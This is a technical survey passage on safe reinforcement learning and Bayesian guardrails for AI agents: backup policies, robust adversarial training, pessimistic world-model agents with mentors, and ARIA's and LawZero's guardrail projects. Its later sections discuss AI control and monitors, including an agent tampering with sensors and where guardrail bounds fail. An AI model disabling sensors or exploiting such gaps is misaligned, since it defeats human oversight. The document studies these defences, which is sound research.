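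At a handover, the agent receives a reward equal to the return that the backup policy is guaranteed to earn from that state. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better without them, for example when the backup policy is guaranteed 5 but another plan can safely earn 8. The budget no longer appears as a separate constraint, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve the problem.

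When the researchers removed these early endings, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the backup policy, and it continued to incur high costs on a cart-pole and a simulated race car. With the endings in place, the agent triggered the backup policy less often as training progressed.

From the first episode, the objective adds an exploration bonus to the task reward, in proportion to the model's uncertainty. On the cart-pole, the agent left the safe region unexplored when the bonus's weight was too small and wasted episodes on exploration when it was too large. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes the bonus and instead requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty along its path. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the agent runs it.

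Theorem 2 of the SOOPER paper bounds the *cumulative regret*, which is the total return lost over $N$ episodes compared with always running the best safe policy:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the information gain, which grows slowly with $N$ for smooth kernels. The average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. This is a stronger kind of promise than ActSafe's, which concerns only the final policy. As a forecast it is just as loose. If $\Gamma$ stayed at 20 and the hidden constants equalled 1, the average loss would fall to 1 after about 1.3 billion episodes. The theorem relies on Theorem 1 for safety, so it inherits the gap described above.

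### What the backup policy has to be

Wendl and colleagues call the backup policy a *policy prior* because it also contains knowledge about the task. It must satisfy the budget under every model in the initial plausible set. From every state of the true system, it must also incur no more cost than the best safe policy would, which is harder to check.

Suppose the best route for a car runs through a narrow gap at an expected cost of 0.2, but the backup policy would try to turn around inside the gap at a cost of 3. With a budget of 1, SOOPER never lets the car enter the gap, however accurate its model of the dynamics is. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this case. In such cases, the algorithm converges to the best policy among those from which the backup policy could always take over within the budget.

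A good prior policy also speeds up learning. In one test, the robot had to find a target half as wide as the one its prior had trained on. Agents that learned from scratch failed within 200 episodes, even with a prior or a simple braking policy as a backup to keep them safe. An agent that started from the prior but used braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Benchmarks, camera images and a race car

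The experiments used ensembles of neural networks and a tuned uncertainty multiplier, so neither theorem applies to them. In five simulated tasks, the backup policies came from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test system. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three alternatives that started from the same policies. SAILR also switches to a backup policy, while CRPO and a primal-dual method solve the constrained problem without guaranteeing safety during training.

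SOOPER was the only method to stay within the budget on all five tasks throughout training. On each task, its final reward was at least comparable to the best among the methods that met the constraint. The researchers ran five random seeds per task and averaged the costs over 128 episodes. This average estimates the expected cost but could hide a few very bad episodes.

They also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from $-1$ to 1. This noise violates the theorem's assumptions because it passes through the dynamics instead of being added to the next state, but the costs still stayed within the budget. In another test, the backup policy came from 2 million recorded transitions instead of a simulator, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

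In the image task, a cart-pole agent received three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images. An encoder trained under different dynamics compressed them, and SOOPER learned a model of the compressed states. SOOPER met the constraint and came close to optimal performance. Because the encoder had already learned to represent what mattered for this task, the test avoided much of the difficulty of hidden hazards.

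The most demanding test was on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second. It had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres, despite delays in the motors and the motion-capture system. The backup policy came from a physics simulator and took a wide, slow route. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the backup policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

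### Exploring without going back to the start

ActSafe and SOOPER both learn in episodes, so someone has to carry the race car back to the start after each one. This is not possible for a drone in flight or a vehicle on a public road. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets by using *model predictive control*. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and replans from the system's new state.

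Every plan must keep the state within its limits at each step and end in a region where a known policy can keep the system indefinitely. Both conditions must hold under all plausible models and all permitted noise. For a drone, the final region could be a set of slow hovering states. The controller may replan before it gets there. If it finds no new plan that meets both conditions, it can finish the old one, so it always has a safe plan to follow.

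A limit on the state at every step is stricter than a budget on expected cost. It can be enforced here because Prajapat and colleagues assume the noise is bounded. With normally distributed noise, no controller could guarantee that the state stays in a bounded safe region forever.

### Why a failed plan still teaches something

An agent with an inaccurate model cannot reliably reach the state it plans to measure. Prajapat and colleagues have the agent learn from the attempt whether or not it gets there. The agent looks for a plan that is safe under every model and reaches a very uncertain state under at least one. If the system arrives near that state, the agent takes the planned measurement. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been wrong along the way, and the data collected on the trajectory show where.

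To make this precise, suppose the error band is at most $\epsilon_c$ wide at every state on the path and the noise never exceeds $\bar\omega$. Errors compound by a factor of at most $L$ per step, as before, so after $h$ steps the planned and real states differ by at most

$$(\epsilon_c+\bar\omega)(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1}).$$

A larger difference proves that the band was wider than $\epsilon_c$ somewhere on the path. If the difference is smaller, the system is close to the target, where the band is almost as wide as at the target itself. Both cases yield a useful measurement as long as the band at the target is at least

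$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w(\epsilon_c+\bar\omega)(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1}),$$

where $h$ is now the full length of the plan and $L_w$ limits how fast the width changes between states.

With 20 steps, $L=1$, $L_w=0.5$, $\epsilon_c=0.01$ and no noise, the target must be 0.11 wide. At $L=1.1$ the required width rises to 0.30, and it grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Noise limits what the agent can learn this way. If the noise can reach 0.01 per step, $\epsilon_d$ never falls below 0.1 at $L=1$, however small $\epsilon_c$ is.

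The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the state and controls stay within their limits at all times. It also guarantees that exploration ends after finitely many plans, when no safely reachable state is uncertain enough to be worth visiting. Like ActSafe's theorem, it covers only policies reachable through small safe changes. For plans of 20 steps, noise of 0.1, $\epsilon_c=0.01$ and $\beta_n\gamma_n=150$, the bound on the number of plans is about 32 million. Here $\beta_n$ is the squared confidence multiplier.

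### Stopping when more knowledge would not pay

Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the task needs only a small part of them. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore computes, after each model update, the highest return that any plan could have under some plausible model and a return that a certified plan is sure to achieve. If these are 10 and 9.8, further exploration can gain at most 0.2. The agent stops exploring once the difference is small enough, and its final plan is then close to the best one over the planning horizon.

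Until then, SageDynX looks for informative states, preferably near the plan that promises the highest return, and replans as soon as it has new measurements. Its theorem requires more prior knowledge than the previous one, because the agent must already know the dynamics in the safe region almost exactly.

Prajapat and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation with ten random seeds. A drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path inside a box while aerodynamic forces disturbed it. A car with four state variables had to follow a reference path without leaving the track. They compared the algorithm with a controller that never updated its model and with one that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task.

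On both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the other methods' cumulative regret, measured against a controller that knew the true dynamics. It strayed from the path early on to collect data and then followed it closely. Computing a sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. SageDynX's advantage over the two-stage controller supports exploring while performing the task, which SOOPER also does.

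### Choosing between the three

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SageDynX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem promises | Expected cost within budget in every episode | Expected discounted cost within budget in every episode (the proof fails with noise) | State and controls within limits at every step |
| Safe starting point | At least one safe policy | A backup policy that is safe under every initial model | A region the system can stay in and move around in under every initial model |
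| Noise in the theorem | Normally distributed | Normally distributed | Bounded |
| Resets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models in the tests | Gaussian processes, ensembles | Ensembles | Gaussian processes |

All three theorems also need a norm bound for the dynamics, which engineers rarely know. Given that bound, the guarantees differ most over long training runs. ActSafe's image experiments lasted 5 million steps, or 5,000 episodes. If the budget allowed an expected 0.001 crashes per episode, five crashes could occur during training even if the guarantee held throughout. SageDynX limits the probability of even one violation over the whole run to $\delta$. Other, weaker guarantees allow violations as long as their total grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

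A strict limit on the state is not always feasible, however, because the controller needs a plan that keeps the state within the limit under every plausible model and all permitted noise. In a crowded warehouse there may be no such plan, while a small budget for light contact with boxes would let the robot work. An expected budget also suits harms that add up, such as wear or energy use.

SageDynX has the smallest gap between the proved and the tested algorithm. It uses Gaussian processes in both, and it replaces the full set of plausible models with sampled functions, which keeps the guarantee if there are enough of them. ActSafe's Gaussian-process tests have the next smallest gap. For ActSafe's image version and for SOOPER, the safety evidence is experimental. SOOPER was tested on a real car, among other systems, while SageDynX has so far been tested only on simulated flying and driving,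 where the engineer can set a noise limit and be certain it holds.

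## Adding an outside adversary to model uncertainty

Outside influences that are neither model error nor random noise can also affect a system, such as gusts of wind acting on a drone or other drivers reacting to a merging car. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that an aggressive merge may provoke a driver to block, while hesitation may encourage others to close the gap.

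To describe such influences, we can add a second input to the dynamics:

$$x_{k+1} = f^\star(x_k,u_k,\bar u_k)+\omega_k .$$

An outside adversary picks $\bar u_k$ using a policy $\bar\pi$ that depends on the state. The engineer decides beforehand what this adversary can do, for example how hard it can push the drone. The dynamics are still unknown, so the hallucinated disturbance $\eta$ remains as a second adversary.

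### Only one opponent weakens with data

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the model is $x'=0.5x$, the cost is $|x|$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose a gust can move the state by up to 0.1 per step, and the error band also has a half-width of 0.1. Together, the gust and the model error can shift the state by up to 0.2 per step, and the worst-case cost from $x=1$ is 5.09. With enough data, the error band shrinks to zero and the worst-case cost falls to 3.45. More data cannot lower it further because the gusts remain.

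An engineer who treats wind as model error may see the error band shrink during a calm week and certify a controller that fails in the next storm. Treating uncertainty about the model as an outside disturbance like wind makes the controller too cautious, and it stays that way even as more data improves the model.

To separate the outside force from model uncertainty, the learner has to record the force's action $\bar u$, because the model takes it as an input. Robots often can't measure it. For example, the egg-serving robot of Seo and Bajcsy cannot measure the oil on its spatula, so a single adversary has to represent both the outside force and model uncertainty.

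### How RH-UCRL uses both

RH-UCRL, which Curi and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the optimistic algorithm H-UCRL to problems with an outside adversary. Write $J(f,\pi,\bar\pi)$ for the expected total reward over an episode of $T$ steps. The algorithm calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for any pair of policies:

$$J^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi)=\max_{\eta} J(\mu+\beta\,\Sigma\,\eta,\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad J^{(p)}(\pi,\bar\pi)=\min_{\eta} J(\mu+\beta\,\Sigma\,\eta,\pi,\bar\pi).$$

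If the model is well-calibrated, the true return lies between them. In episode $n$, the algorithm chooses

$$\pi_n\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J^{(o)}_n(\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad \bar\pi_n\in\arg\min_{\bar\pi}J^{(p)}_n(\pi_n,\bar\pi).$$

The learner chooses the agent's policy $\pi_n$ by assuming the worst outside adversary and the most favorable plausible dynamics. The adversary's policy is the attack that could hurt $\pi_n$ most under any plausible model. Both policies then run on the real system, so the learner must also control the outside force during training. For the braking car, this could mean a test track where the learner also chooses the road surface.

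The proof shows why the adversary should be pessimistic. The best achievable worst-case return is at most $J^{(o)}_n(\pi_n,\bar\pi_n)$, because $\pi_n$ maximises an optimistic estimate. The worst-case return of $\pi_n$ is at least $J^{(p)}_n(\pi_n,\bar\pi_n)$, because $\bar\pi_n$ minimises a pessimistic one. The agent's shortfall in episode $n$ is therefore at most the difference between the two estimates. A large difference means the two policies lead through uncertain states, and running them together reduces that uncertainty. An adversary chosen using the average prediction might never try a damaging attack whose effect was still unclear.

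After the last episode, RH-UCRL returns the policy $\pi_n$ with the highest pessimistic estimate, $J^{(p)}_n(\pi_n,\bar\pi_n)$. Suppose one policy has an optimistic estimate of 10 and a pessimistic estimate of 2, while another has 7 and 6. The first is worth running because the agent would learn a lot from it, but the second is better to deploy because its return is at least 6 against every permitted adversary.

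The robust regret $R(N)$ adds up, over $N$ episodes, how far each policy's worst-case return falls short of the best possible. With high probability,

$$R(N)=\mathcal O\big(L_r\,C^T\beta_N^T\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{N\,\Gamma_N}\big),\qquad C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2}.$$

Here $\Gamma_N$ is the largest total squared uncertainty that can accumulate over $N$ episodes, and the constants $L$ bound how fast each function can change. For Gaussian processes with linear or squared-exponential kernels, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

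The horizon appears as an exponent, as it did in HAMBO's bound. With $L_\sigma=0.1$, the other rates equal to 1 and $\beta=2$, each extra step multiplies the bound by more than 7.6. For ten-step episodes, the theory guarantees a final policy within 1 of the best only after about $7\times10^{21}\,\Gamma_N$ episodes.

### Wind, faulty actuators and changing mass

Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL on six simulated systems, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and an inverted pendulum, with three kinds of adversary.

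| Setting | What the adversary controls | Result for RH-UCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Forces on parts of the body at each step | Clearly the best worst-case returns overall |
| Action-robust | A share of the actions, mixed at random with the agent's | Best worst-case returns on most systems |
| Parameter-robust | The mass, once per episode, usually from 0.001 to 2 times normal | Nearly constant returns across masses, except on Walker |

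The experiments measured worst-case returns in the first two settings by freezing each trained policy and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. In the adversarial setting, only RH-UCRL kept the inverted pendulum balanced. Two other methods had balanced it against their own training adversaries but failed against the new ones.

In the parameter-robust pendulum test, one variant of RH-UCRL used an adversary that relied on the average prediction. This adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent learned to balance only a light pendulum and performed poorly with other masses. Simpler variants like this one did better in the action-robust setting, possibly because the agent and the adversary shared the same controls and so explored enough anyway.

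The newly trained adversaries may also have missed the worst attack. The theorem does not cover the experiments, because they used neural-network ensembles with $\beta$ fixed at 1.

### The worst attack on reward and the worst attack on safety

RH-UCRL maximises reward and has no safety constraint. Ganguly and colleagues add one in RHC-UCRL. They score safety by a utility $U(f,\pi,\bar\pi)$, an expected total for which higher values are safer, and require it to be at least $b$ against every adversary:

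$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J(f^\star,\pi,\bar\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\bar\pi}U(f^\star,\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b .$$

The lowest return and the lowest safety score may come from different adversaries. Suppose a driver in the next lane can either block the merging car, for a return of 2 and a safety score of 10, or let it in and then brake sharply, for a return of 8 and a safety score of 4. The two minima are 2 and 4, which add up to 6. But each behaviour gives a total of 12, so a single adversary that minimises the sum can't get it below 12.

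The usual way to handle a constraint is the *Lagrangian method*, which gives safety a weight $\lambda$, maximises $J+\lambda(U-b)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ until the constraint holds. In ordinary constrained problems, the right weight gives the same best value as the constrained problem, provided some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. This property is called *strong duality*.

Strong duality holds there because any mixture of the states that two policies visit is also visited by some single policy, in the same proportions. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this property can fail when each policy faces its own worst-case model. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) adds that the existence of a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare no longer guarantees strong duality.

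*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example, which can be pictured as a machine that is either running or in maintenance. The discount factor is 0.5. Each step of running earns 1. Each step of maintenance earns nothing but adds 1 to a maintenance total, and the discounted total must be at least 0.1. At each running step, the policy requests maintenance with probability $q$, and the workshop grants the request with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for earnings is a grant probability of 0.75, because maintenance is then most frequent, while the worst case for the constraint is 0.25.

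The best policy that meets the constraint has $q=0.42$ and a worst-case return of 1.727, but no value of the Lagrange multiplier makes the Lagrangian method choose it. The best response is never to request maintenance when the multiplier is below 2.45, and always to request it when the multiplier is above 2.45. The lowest value the method can reach by varying the multiplier is 1.755, which leaves a *duality gap* of 0.027. (The paper reports a much larger gap, 21/22, but for a required total of 1, which no policy can meet.) Because of the gap, the standard proof that multiplier-adjusting algorithms succeed no longer applies, though, as Ma and colleagues note, a gap doesn't prove that all of them fail.

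*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) restores strong duality by letting the agent choose at random among deterministic policies before each run. In the machine example, the agent would always request maintenance in 45 per cent of runs and never in the rest. This gives the right averages but is a poor remedy for a safety constraint, because more than half of the runs get no maintenance.

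### A penalty that ignores extra safety

RHC-UCRL instead maximises

$$\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J(f,\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\,\big[b-U(f,\pi,\bar\pi)\big]_+\Big],$$

where $[z]_+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a large fixed number. The Lagrangian method rewards safety beyond the requirement, which is why it may choose constant maintenance. The one-sided penalty gives no credit for the surplus.

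A single adversary is now enough, apart from a small error. If an attack on safety can cause a substantial violation, the penalty makes it the most damaging attack. Otherwise, the adversary attacks the reward. In the machine example with $\lambda=30$, the method chooses $q=0.397$, and the worst-case maintenance total is 0.0945 instead of 0.1.

The best-scoring policy misses the requirement by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$ if rewards are never negative and an episode's total reward never exceeds $R_{\max}$. A policy that an adversary can push below the requirement by $v$ scores at most $R_{\max}-\lambda v$, and any safe policy scores at least 0, so a policy with $v > R_{\max}/\lambda$ cannot score best.

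### What a vanishing average violation allows

RHC-UCRL selects its policies the same way as RH-UCRL, but with the penalised score in place of the reward. The agent therefore chooses its policy using optimistic estimates of both safety and reward. On a road that could be dry or icy, the braking car may plan for dry asphalt and brake too late for ice. The data from the crash would then correct the model for the next episode.

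Ganguly and colleagues measure safety during learning by the total violation

$$V(N)=\sum_{n=1}^N\big[b-U(f^\star,\pi_n,\bar\pi_n)\big]_+ .$$

Safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones in this sum. If the steepness of the utility is at most $L_U$, the theorem states that, with high probability,

$$R(N)=\mathcal O\big((L_r+\lambda L_U)\,C^T\beta_N^T\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{N\Gamma_N}\big),\qquad V(N)=\mathcal O\big(L_U(1+\alpha)\,C^T\beta_N^T\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{N\Gamma_N}\big).$$

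For ten-step episodes and the rates used above, the factor $C^T\beta_N^T$ is about 660 million.

Both bounds grow faster than $\sqrt N$ because $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ also depend on $N$. The theorem sets $\lambda=N^\kappa$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2, so the regret bound grows roughly like $N^{1/2+\kappa}$. The term $\alpha$ contains an error of order $R_{\max}/\lambda$ from each episode, and these errors add up to order $N^{1-\kappa}$. A larger $\kappa$ therefore improves the bound on violations but worsens the bound on regret. At $\kappa=1/4$ both grow like $N^{3/4}$, so making the bound on the average violation ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

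If the total violation were exactly $N^{3/4}$, it would be 1,000 after 10,000 episodes and a million after 100 million episodes. The average violation per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but the theorem does not rule out a serious violation in any single episode, whereas ActSafe's guarantee applies to every episode. Optimistic learning may be acceptable in a simulator or on a padded test track, but it is hardly acceptable on a public road.

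The theorem's violation count also includes only violations under the adversary that actually played, $\bar\pi_n$. Because $\bar\pi_n$ minimises the penalised score, any other attack could increase the violation by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$ plus an allowance for model error.

Ganguly and colleagues give no rule for choosing a final policy. An engineer could borrow RH-UCRL's idea and deploy only a policy whose pessimistic safety estimate is at least $b$ against every permitted adversary. This would restore the worst-case test used for certification.

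### Two tests, and the limits of an expected total

The experiments compared RHC-UCRL only with RH-UCRL. In CartPole, the adversary disturbed the speeds of the cart and the pole, and the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 30. RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept the cost below the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less, and its cost stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. In Pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more but was unsafe throughout, whereas RHC-UCRL stayed within the cost limit.

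These results show that the penalty, with tuned weights of 30 and 50, works as intended on two small tasks, but not how RHC-UCRL compares with other constrained methods.

Ganguly and colleagues describe their work as the first on safety-constrained reinforcement learning with an explicit adversary in the dynamics. The related *TCRL* (2026), which appeared two months earlier, trains constrained policies against worst-case state disturbances that are linked over time. Ganguly and colleagues' bounds on regret and constraint violation are their more distinctive contribution.

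*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the highest cost in a run, because the expected total cost can stay low despite a rare catastrophe. It proves, again with only two states, that strong duality can fail for this constraint even when the dynamics are known. Its method minimises the larger of the constraint violation and a scaled-down measure of lost reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, limiting the violation to 0.1 requires dividing the reward term by at least 1,000.

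## Worst-case planning over general world models

The state of a company's computers has no short numerical description, and an agent running them could cause kinds of harm that nobody has thought to specify. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to such agents. Their *world-models* can be any programs that take the history so far and the next action, and output probabilities for the next observation and reward. Their approach does not require any situation to occur more than once.

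### An agent that plans for the worst likely world

The agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each world-model in a countable class. After each step, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's probability by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined posterior exceeds a share $s$, such as 0.95. (Cohen and Hutter call this share $\beta$.) It then follows the policy with the best worst case over the kept set $\mathcal{M}_s$:

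$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_s} V^\pi_\nu ,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each candidate is a complete world, so the adversary cannot combine the worst parts of several, as it could with a rectangular set.

An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it can hand a decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posteriors. It asks the mentor when the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

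Suppose the agent can install updates by hand or run a new script, and believes in three possible worlds.

| World-model | Posterior | Value by hand | Value with script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script works everywhere | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Script fails on a few machines | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Script wipes the backups and all later rewards are 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

With $s=0.9$, the agent keeps only the first two models and runs the script, which is worth at least 0.8. With $s=0.96$, it keeps all three and works by hand. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2 and the agent is sure that the mentor would run the script, it asks with probability 13 per cent. Once the mentor has run the script and rewards continue, the agent rules out the third model and can run the script itself.

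Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking tends to zero. These results assume that the classes of models contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive number. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time. But no theorem bounds how long this takes or how many questions the agent asks first.

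### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the first run of the script. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's prior probability, then with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-s}{w(\mu_E)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor does, or $E$ never happens.

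Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. By the martingale argument used earlier for safety certificates, the probability that the true world's posterior ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior is at most $1/c$. The twin's posterior therefore probably stays above $1-s$. A model that probable must be in the kept set, because the posteriors of the other models cannot sum to more than $s$. Under the twin, any action that triggers $E$ has zero value, so the agent chooses another action, or asks the mentor if every policy has zero value.

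The theorem requires the model class to contain the true world and every other program within certain limits on time and memory. Recognising $E$ must also take little enough computation that the twin stays within those limits. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. But the agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as catastrophes until the mentor tries them.

The required caution can be extreme. If the script works everywhere, the third model in the table is the true world's twin. At $s=0.96$ the theorem guarantees only 20 per cent, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires $s=0.9995$. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of mentor-led actions can raise the probability of the true world, but it doesn't change the ratio of that probability to its twin's. Suppose each extra bit in a program halves its prior, and describing $E$ takes 100 bits. A 99 per cent guarantee then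 requires $1-s$ below about $10^{-32}$, even when the agent is almost certain of everything else.

### Bounding the harm from a single action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks each action another system proposes, much as a safety filter does. Let $h_i$ be the probability of harm from the action according to theory $i$, $P_t(i)$ the posterior probability of theory $i$ after $t$ observations, and $i^\star$ the true theory.

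If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory has a positive prior, it eventually becomes the most probable theory. Choose the theory $\tilde\imath$ with the largest product $P_t(i)\,h_i$, which makes it both plausible and cautious. Then

$$P_t(i^\star)\,h_{\tilde\imath}\ \ge\ P_t(\tilde\imath)\,h_{\tilde\imath}\ \ge\ P_t(i^\star)\,h_{i^\star},$$

and dividing by $P_t(i^\star)$ shows that the true probability of harm is at most $h_{\tilde\imath}$. The proposition does not give the amount of data needed.

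An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues study the reciprocal $1/P_t(i^\star)$. Write $p_i(z)$ for the probability that theory $i$ gives to the next observation $z$. Averaged over what the true theory may produce, the next reciprocal is

$$\sum_z p_{i^\star}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j P_t(j)\,p_j(z)}{P_t(i^\star)\,p_{i^\star}(z)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{P_t(i^\star)} .$$

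The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior never falls below $\delta P_0(i^\star)$. For example, with a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the posterior has at least a 0.95 probability of always staying at or above 0.0005.

The guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least some $\alpha<\delta P_0(i^\star)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is in this set at every step, and

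$$h_{i^\star}\le\max_{i\,\text{kept}}h_i .$$

The paper's set is slightly larger, because the paper compares each theory only with those at least as probable. In the script example, the risk to the backups averaged over the posterior is 5 per cent, but the cautious bound is 100 per cent if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05.

The same reasoning covers some forms of tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. No amount of data collected while the sensors work can distinguish the two. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories in consideration, and if the first counts disabling a sensor as harm, the guardrail blocks that action.

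### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average reward of every arm, which gives 1,024 theories with equal priors. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting.

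With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it refused few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. The version for independent data, whose assumptions this test violates, was about as restrictive as this guardrail with a very small $\alpha$.

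For these 1,024 theories, a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held far more often on average than the theorem guarantees. This average is misleading because, at large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that exploded half the time.

Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the agent often died if the guardrail allowed a 10 per cent risk of explosion per pull. At that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93 per cent.

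### From a guardrail to guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider framework in which such a bound could be used. A *world model* predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces either a proof that the specification is met or a bound on the probability that it is violated. If the verifier cannot show that an output meets the specification, the output is blocked.

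The world model can be a set or distribution of models, so the verifier can use the most cautious plausible one, as Bengio and colleagues do. No one can model people precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible human behaviours and checking the specification against each. Human behaviour then plays the role that the hallucinated disturbance played in physical systems.

They also want run-time monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. Limiting how long the AI runs before a new check makes verification easier and gives the world model fewer chances to be wrong.

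### What exists by late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a "gatekeeper" that would combine a formal world model and safety specifications with machine learning to control other AI agents. Planned uses included energy networks and clinical trials.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis, explains that ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

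It makes sense to start with software because engineers can specify a program's behaviour far more exactly than a society's. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. This result supports formal verification, but the programme didn't test a bound over competing theories of an open-ended world.

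Bengio's own organisation, LawZero, is working more directly on a system meant to predict honestly and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still under construction in November 2026.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory for a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. A limit of $\ln 2$ blocks any prediction that at least doubles the odds, such as one that raises the risk from 1 to about 2 per cent. Because the guardrail measures the increase, it doesn't block harmless answers merely because harm is likely anyway. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even with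 this guardrail.

### When no model is true

All these bounds assume that the true world is among the hypotheses, just as the earlier bounds assumed that the true dynamics lay inside the error band. Cohen and Hutter argue that the class of all computable world-models is broad enough to make this assumption harmless. But an agent that could run in practice would need a much smaller class. That class might not include a world containing a second such agent, because predicting the second agent could require running every model in the class.

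Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive priors put the chance of heads at 60 or 40 per cent. The posterior never settles, and keeps swinging from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in the other. If heads means harm and $\alpha=0.01$, there is a 14 per cent chance that the guardrail has dropped the 60 per cent theory after 100 tosses. Its estimate of the risk is then at most 40 per cent, when the true risk is 50 per cent.

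For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior still concentrates on the theories that fit the data best. But the best-fitting theory may underestimate harm, especially if harm is rare in the data. In the coin example, a run-time monitor would detect that both theories are wrong, since 500 heads in 1,000 tosses are very unlikely under either. It would not help with a catastrophe that happens before there is any sign that the models are wrong.

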